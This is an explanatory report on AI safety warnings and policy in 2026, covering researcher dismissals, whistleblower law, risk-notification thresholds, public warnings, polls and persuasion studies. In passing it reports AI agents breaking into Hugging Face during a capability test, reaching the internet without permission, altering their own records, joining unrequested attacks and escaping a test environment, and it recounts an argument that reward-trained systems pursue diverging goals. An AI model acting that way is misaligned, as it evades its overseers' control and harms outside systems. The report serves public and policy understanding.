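Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave only one reason for firing him, the way he had communicated with METR, and gave it in conversation without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said he was told that he talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking the company's intellectual property. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing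 of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes their posts and a letter of 8 October in which all three warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid. According to Global News, the three also wrote in the letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and had also found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. The company denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors (ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026)). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that the Wall Street Journal's sources described the allegation as sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

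OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since someone can raise justified concerns and also break a rule on confidential information. Either way, other employees may become more careful about what they tell evaluators. OpenAI could reduce this effect, without revealing anything about the three researchers, by publishing a clear rule on what staff may share with an organisation like METR.

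SB 53 gives staff only limited protection in such cases. Its special rules cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. These employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The rules don't cover reports to outside evaluators, journalists or the public. If these rules were the only protection, a researcher with evidence of a serious danger might be safer sending it to the attorney general than to METR.

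Employees whose reports do qualify have strong protection. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large companies must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois also protects whistleblowers, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), but New York's RAISE Act has no section on them. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, go further because they can also protect people who tell the public, for example if the danger is imminent or officials have failed to act.

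### What Anthropic told investors

American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to tell investors about the main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. An opinion columnist in Mint counted three mentions of "existential risks to humanity" and 22 of national security in Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026. The columnist concluded that Anthropic's real warning was about how governments would restrict its products.

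A word count is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. A prospectus covers losses to shareholders, so it naturally devotes more space to a ban on selling a model than to human extinction. Companies also list almost anything that could go wrong, usually without probabilities, because leaving a risk out is more dangerous for them than including it. Still, Anthropic is legally responsible for the document in a way that its staff are not for their social media posts. Investors who read it know that the company takes the possibility of extinction seriously enough to mention, but not whether it thinks the chance is 0.1% or 10%.

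### Could AI have a notification threshold?

AI has no equivalent of NASA's 1% threshold for asteroids, but regulators, companies and researchers have used or proposed several possible triggers.

Computing power is the simplest measure. The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ calculations are easy to check, and a company knows before training whether it will cross them. But they don't measure what a model can do, and a more efficient method could produce a dangerous model below the thresholds.

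A threshold based on capability is closer to the danger. The state laws make large companies define such thresholds in their frameworks, for example the point at which a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Each company chooses its own, so the same model might require action at one company and not at another. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. The chance of seeing at least one success is

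1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18% in 10 attempts, and 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87% in 100.

A rule that requires a company to give notice "if the model can do this" has to specify how many attempts the model gets, or the company could stay below the threshold by testing very little.

Regulators could also copy NASA and use the probability of catastrophe itself. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, recommends using probabilities to help decide where to set capability thresholds, but not yet relying on them for decisions about particular models, because the estimates are too unreliable. This seems right for a binding rule, because if one company's experts say 0.9% and another's say 1.1%, the difference reflects who was asked more than how dangerous the models are.

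The Hugging Face case suggests requiring notice when warning signs appear, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission or altering its own records. Staff can observe these events without estimating any probability, and under this rule OpenAI would have had to notify someone in May. Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* reports that after the break-in, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents. The drawback is the number of notices. California's figure of more than 80 incidents comes from one company, and a regulator with a small staff might overlook the important one, as OpenAI's own responders did.

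On 4 September, the legislators who wrote the three state laws, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, asked the leading companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with outside parties to verify it (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). An agreement could set common thresholds much sooner than a law could. But companies could leave it, and they would be writing the rules for their own warnings.

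Companies can object that any notice gives away trade secrets or helps attackers. This is a serious objection to publishing test methods or unrepaired flaws, but a short notice that a model has crossed an agreed threshold reveals little about how the company built it. Rivals would still learn how far the company has got, and thieves would learn which model is worth stealing. A confidential notice to a regulator avoids most of these risks, provided the regulator can keep its files secure.

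A company can report only what it finds. If every alarming result leads to paperwork, bad publicity or a lawsuit, managers have a reason to test less and to leave odd behaviour unexplained. A reporting requirement therefore works better if companies must also look for problems. Auditors could check this by asking what tests a company ran and how it followed up its alerts.

A private notice to a regulator, like an early alert to a few astronomers, can have a much lower threshold than a public warning. The quarterly summaries that companies send to California work somewhat like this. But SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary must contain, so two companies with the same test results could give officials very different ideas of the danger.

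## How did the public and governments respond to the AI warnings of 2026?

People who worked at AI companies, or had just left, published the best-known AI warnings of 2026 on social media and personal websites rather than going through a regulator. One researcher's post on X had about 175 million views by late September, according to *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026).

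### What the warnings said

| Date (2026) | Who | Warning or request |
|---|---|---|
| July | 1,171 employees of AI companies | Progress may outrun human control, so governments need ways to pace it |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic | Resigns and accuses AI companies of "gambling with our lives" |
| By 9 September | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | Agrees with Coxon and puts the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade |
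| 9 September | Paul Christiano, joining OpenAI's board | Puts the risk of losing control of AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three |
| 11 September | Joe Benton, formerly of Anthropic | Humanity "may not survive this transition" |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | The industry must slow down |
| 16 September | 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society | Send its president an open letter about the pace of AI |

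The July statement was milder than some of the coverage suggested. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make a slowdown possible. They argued that AI might soon automate AI research and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. The statement doesn't mention extinction or give a probability. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported instead that the signatories wanted the government to slow AI development. Sanger and Volz describe a letter from more than 1,300 computer scientists, which is probably the same statement after more people had signed.

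Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes his claim that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives toned down their fears in public. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translates more of the thread, reports that he thought developers carried on because many people at OpenAI hadn't taken the risks to heart, while people at Anthropic understood them but wanted to get there first because they expected nobody else to act responsibly. Coxon thought the July break-in at Hugging Face had made an agreement between American companies more feasible.

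Coxon was mostly reporting other people's beliefs, so his post is better evidence of what researchers fear than of how dangerous AI is. Hubinger confirmed part of the post in his reply. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in line with human goals, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* adds that Hubinger thought the company was doing its best but wasn't on track to solve the problem.

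Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had cooperated in attacks nobody had asked for. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

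1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, including desks, access badges and laptops for the evaluators, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. He believed researchers could learn a lot from current models, so an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

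Amodei's forecast has an end date of September 2027, but it will still be hard to check. He predicted what agents might be able to do, so a year without a disaster could mean either that he was wrong or that the safeguards worked.

### What the probabilities referred to

Hubinger's and Christiano's figures describe different events over different periods, although they look similar. Hubinger estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the chance of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", after which, he wrote, most people could die.

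If a risk stays the same from year to year and adds up to 10% over ten years, it is about 1% a year. Christiano gave 4% for the first year alone. At a steady 4% a year, the risk over three years would be

1 − 0.96³ = 11.5%.

Christiano's figure for three years is 15%, so he must expect the risk to grow to about 6% a year in the second and third years. The two researchers' estimates may differ partly because people could lose control of AI and survive. Hubinger also said "above" 10%, so his estimate could be much higher.

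Christiano put his numbers in a footnote and explained that they were his subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise or stable model. This is good practice, but such details are easily lost in news reports. Ahmed, for example, wrote that Coxon had warned of an extinction-level event "in the next decade", when Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", which was about four years away.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argued that the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and rejected the idea that building it was like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". This makes AI different from an asteroid, but it's a reason for experts to state the conditions behind their numbers rather than avoid giving numbers. An expert could say, for instance, that the risk is 15% if companies carry on as they are and 3% if they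 slow down. A government would learn more from those two numbers than from a single average, because the difference between them is the benefit of slowing down.

### How governments answered

On 10 September a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He said, "No, I don't have any," and added that his concern was losing to China. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

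Trump had denied the danger, but he then began to accept that it needed some management. On 4 October he announced a task force on superintelligence, led by the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China. But on 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

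Some people close to the administration questioned the motives behind the warnings. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Coxon's warnings a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public" into accepting regulation. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for the new fears. Michael Garcia, who left the US cybersecurity agency in June, said some officials wanted to do more about AI safety but were afraid of getting ahead of the president.

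Sanger and Volz contrast this with Vice President Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine," developed after the attacks of September 2001, which required the government to act on even a remote risk if the consequences were grave enough. The doctrine is a poor guide because it leaves out C, the cost of acting. A 1% chance of extinction would easily justify paying for more tests and telling the public, but it doesn't settle whether a particular treaty or ban would do more good than harm.

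British ministers took the warnings more seriously, with reservations. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in late September that when people in the laboratories are very worried, "you have to take that seriously". He accepted that models sometimes go beyond their instructions, but thought it took "quite significant and severe" leaps of logic to get from that to a threat to human existence. He was more concerned about cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks. Official statements rarely include a minister's own view of how plausible the worst case is, as Narayan's did.

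Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations in September that the leading AI companies were a "multiplier of risk". On 30 November he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would pursue this when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. A week earlier António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks.

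These plans depend heavily on the United States and China. Ahmed writes that the White House reportedly warned G20 members to keep their "hands off" AI. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's leaders also rejected Amodei's proposal. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development, a predictable reading given that Amodei's essay also promised to preserve America's lead.

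### What Americans told pollsters

At least four American polls published in the second half of September asked about the danger from AI. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on a poll that Public First conducted for Politico, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on one by Reuters and Ipsos. The third is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

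| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | "Almost certain" 17%, "significant" 20%, moderate 26% |
| Politico/Public First | same | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue for the benefits | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | Good 55%, bad 13% |
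| Quinnipiac | published 30 September, US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35% |
| Quinnipiac | same | What US companies should do (four options) | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the fourth poll on 18 September. Most Americans surveyed worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

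Many Americans think AI could be catastrophic, but it is hard to tell from the polls how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who sees a "moderate" risk could mean 1% or 40%, and "eventually" destroying humanity could mean in 5 years or 500. The polls therefore don't show that two-thirds of Americans agree with Hubinger.

High levels of concern in September also do not show that the warnings caused them, unless a pollster had asked the same question before and can show a change. Reuters and Ipsos had asked the same question before, but it was about AI's effect on society, not extinction. The share who thought the effect was negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since they first asked in March. If the August sample was about as large as September's, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 4 points, so opinion may not have changed. In Quinnipiac's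 poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

The change was small even though 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The warnings may have confirmed what many already believed, or they may have changed people's views of extinction without changing their views of AI's effect on society so far. The August poll also came after the Hugging Face break-in, so some people may have already changed their minds by then.

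Support for slowing AI development depended on the options each poll offered. It was 48% when the alternative was to continue for the sake of the benefits, 55% when people were asked only whether a slowdown was good or bad, and 77% when Quinnipiac offered both stopping and slowing. Supporters of slowing outnumbered opponents by a wide margin in each poll, so the direction of public opinion is much more certain than the level of support. Even among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% favoured a pause, and 60% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

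In one question, Quinnipiac asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes. Mentioning the slowdown makes the answer more informative, though respondents didn't have to give up anything themselves.

There is much less evidence of what people did. Viewing a post or answering a pollster takes almost no effort, and earlier research on climate messages found that concern often doesn't lead people to make an effort. Some members of Congress responded to Coxon's resignation by proposing to investigate AI companies. Until then, Sanger and Volz report, many lawmakers had thought about AI mainly because voters disliked new data centres. Those voters had acted because of noise and building work near their homes, not the risk of extinction.

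The companies changed their behaviour somewhat more. According to Alberto, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Anthropic in promising to let independent evaluators in. OpenAI also paused training in late September, but it did so after another escape from a test environment, so public opinion probably had little to do with the pause.

### What happens when people hear the argument

In principle, experiments can separate the effect of a warning from that of other news. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 audience members who completed surveys both before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligence, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin,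 a physicist, then put objections to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

People chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. The median could only move in big jumps because the researchers counted each range as a single number, such as 50% for 40–60% and 70% for 60–80%.

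The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine raised them and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to mean much.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk on this subject and was already far more worried than most specialists. In a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers, the median answer was 5% to a similar question that did not assume companies would be unimpeded. The Harvard event had no comparison group, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Soares and Kestin were studying their own event, so they had an interest in its success, though they are open about these limitations. The Harvard survey shows that an hour of argument can raise the estimates of interested newcomers that same evening, but it does not show whether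 the change lasts.

A text can also change some views. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects what readers think of it, and found little or no immediate effect. They also gave a separate group a "Doomsday" packet of three real articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. Their analysis of this group covers the 97 people who passed a reading test.

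Afterwards these readers thought AI's effect on society was worse, and had less faith that testing could make AI safe. The Bayes factor for safety testing was about 37, meaning that the results were about 37 times more likely if reading changed people's views than if it didn't. For AI's effect on society it was about 147,000.

The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject closest to the September warnings. One possible reason is that the questions on this subject asked before reading differed from those asked after, which makes a change harder to detect. A frightening article may lower people's opinion of AI in general more reliably than it persuades them of the specific danger it describes.

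### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics accept that the warnings change opinions but object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, 10,800 participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Similarly, even after a month of warnings about uncontrollable AI, 52% of Quinnipiac respondents were more concerned about people using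 AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the objection, that people have a finite pool of worry. But critics can make a stronger argument that institutions have limited space and time. A newspaper has only one front page and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, so one subject can displace another even if readers care about both. Covid-19, for example, seems to have displaced climate change in British tweets. To test the argument about institutions, researchers would need to count hearings, articles and research grants before and after September 2026 rather than survey readers.

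Work on one subject can also help with the other. For example, outside evaluators who look for agents escaping control could look for bias or weak security during the same visits, if their contracts allow it.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products as dangerously powerful. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) repeats the charge when discussing a blog post in which Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown. Only days earlier, the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

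Coxon, who had just resigned from the company he was criticising, wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Amodei replied that Anthropic had kept studying and publicising the risks even when people accused it of hype. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important.

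A commercial motive makes a warning weaker evidence, but not worthless. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. If a company would issue a warning 80% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, hearing one should raise their estimate to about 30%. If the company would instead warn 40% of the time when the danger isn't real, because warnings sell products, the estimate should rise only to about 10%. Warnings from former employees and outside researchers with nothing to sell therefore deserve more weight than a chief executive's, unless they are repeating what they heard inside the company.

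Sincerity also matters less than who benefits from the proposed remedy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and asks why the industry should regulate itself. A sincere executive might still prefer rules that his own company can easily meet. Most Americans seem to share Karpf's doubts, since 74% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Embedded evaluators would partly answer the objection, provided the companies couldn't choose them, limit what they see or stop them from publishing.

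### Do the warnings overstate what anyone knows?

In Christiano's argument, AI first automates AI research, which he thinks could take from several months to several years. Each advance would then speed up the next, leading to superintelligence within months. These systems would pursue goals that differ from their developers', because training rewards them for getting high scores by whatever means work, and people would permanently lose control. Christiano calls the evidence that progress would accelerate so quickly "very uncertain".

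In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will come more slowly because people and organisations take longer to change. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which would be useful whether or not superintelligence arrives. Narayan raised the same doubt more briefly in the remark about leaps of logic.

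An example with invented numbers shows how reasonable people can end up far apart. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 40% chance that AI research becomes fully automated within three years, a 50% chance that this leads to superintelligence, and a 50% chance that people then lose control. The total is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%.

A second expert who halves each of these figures gets 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.25%, an eighth of the first expert's estimate. Neither expert could call the danger negligible. Publishing the separate figures would show the public where the experts disagree and which evidence could narrow the gap. The first figure is probably the easiest to check, because companies can measure how much of their own research AI already does, and outside evaluators could confirm the measurements.
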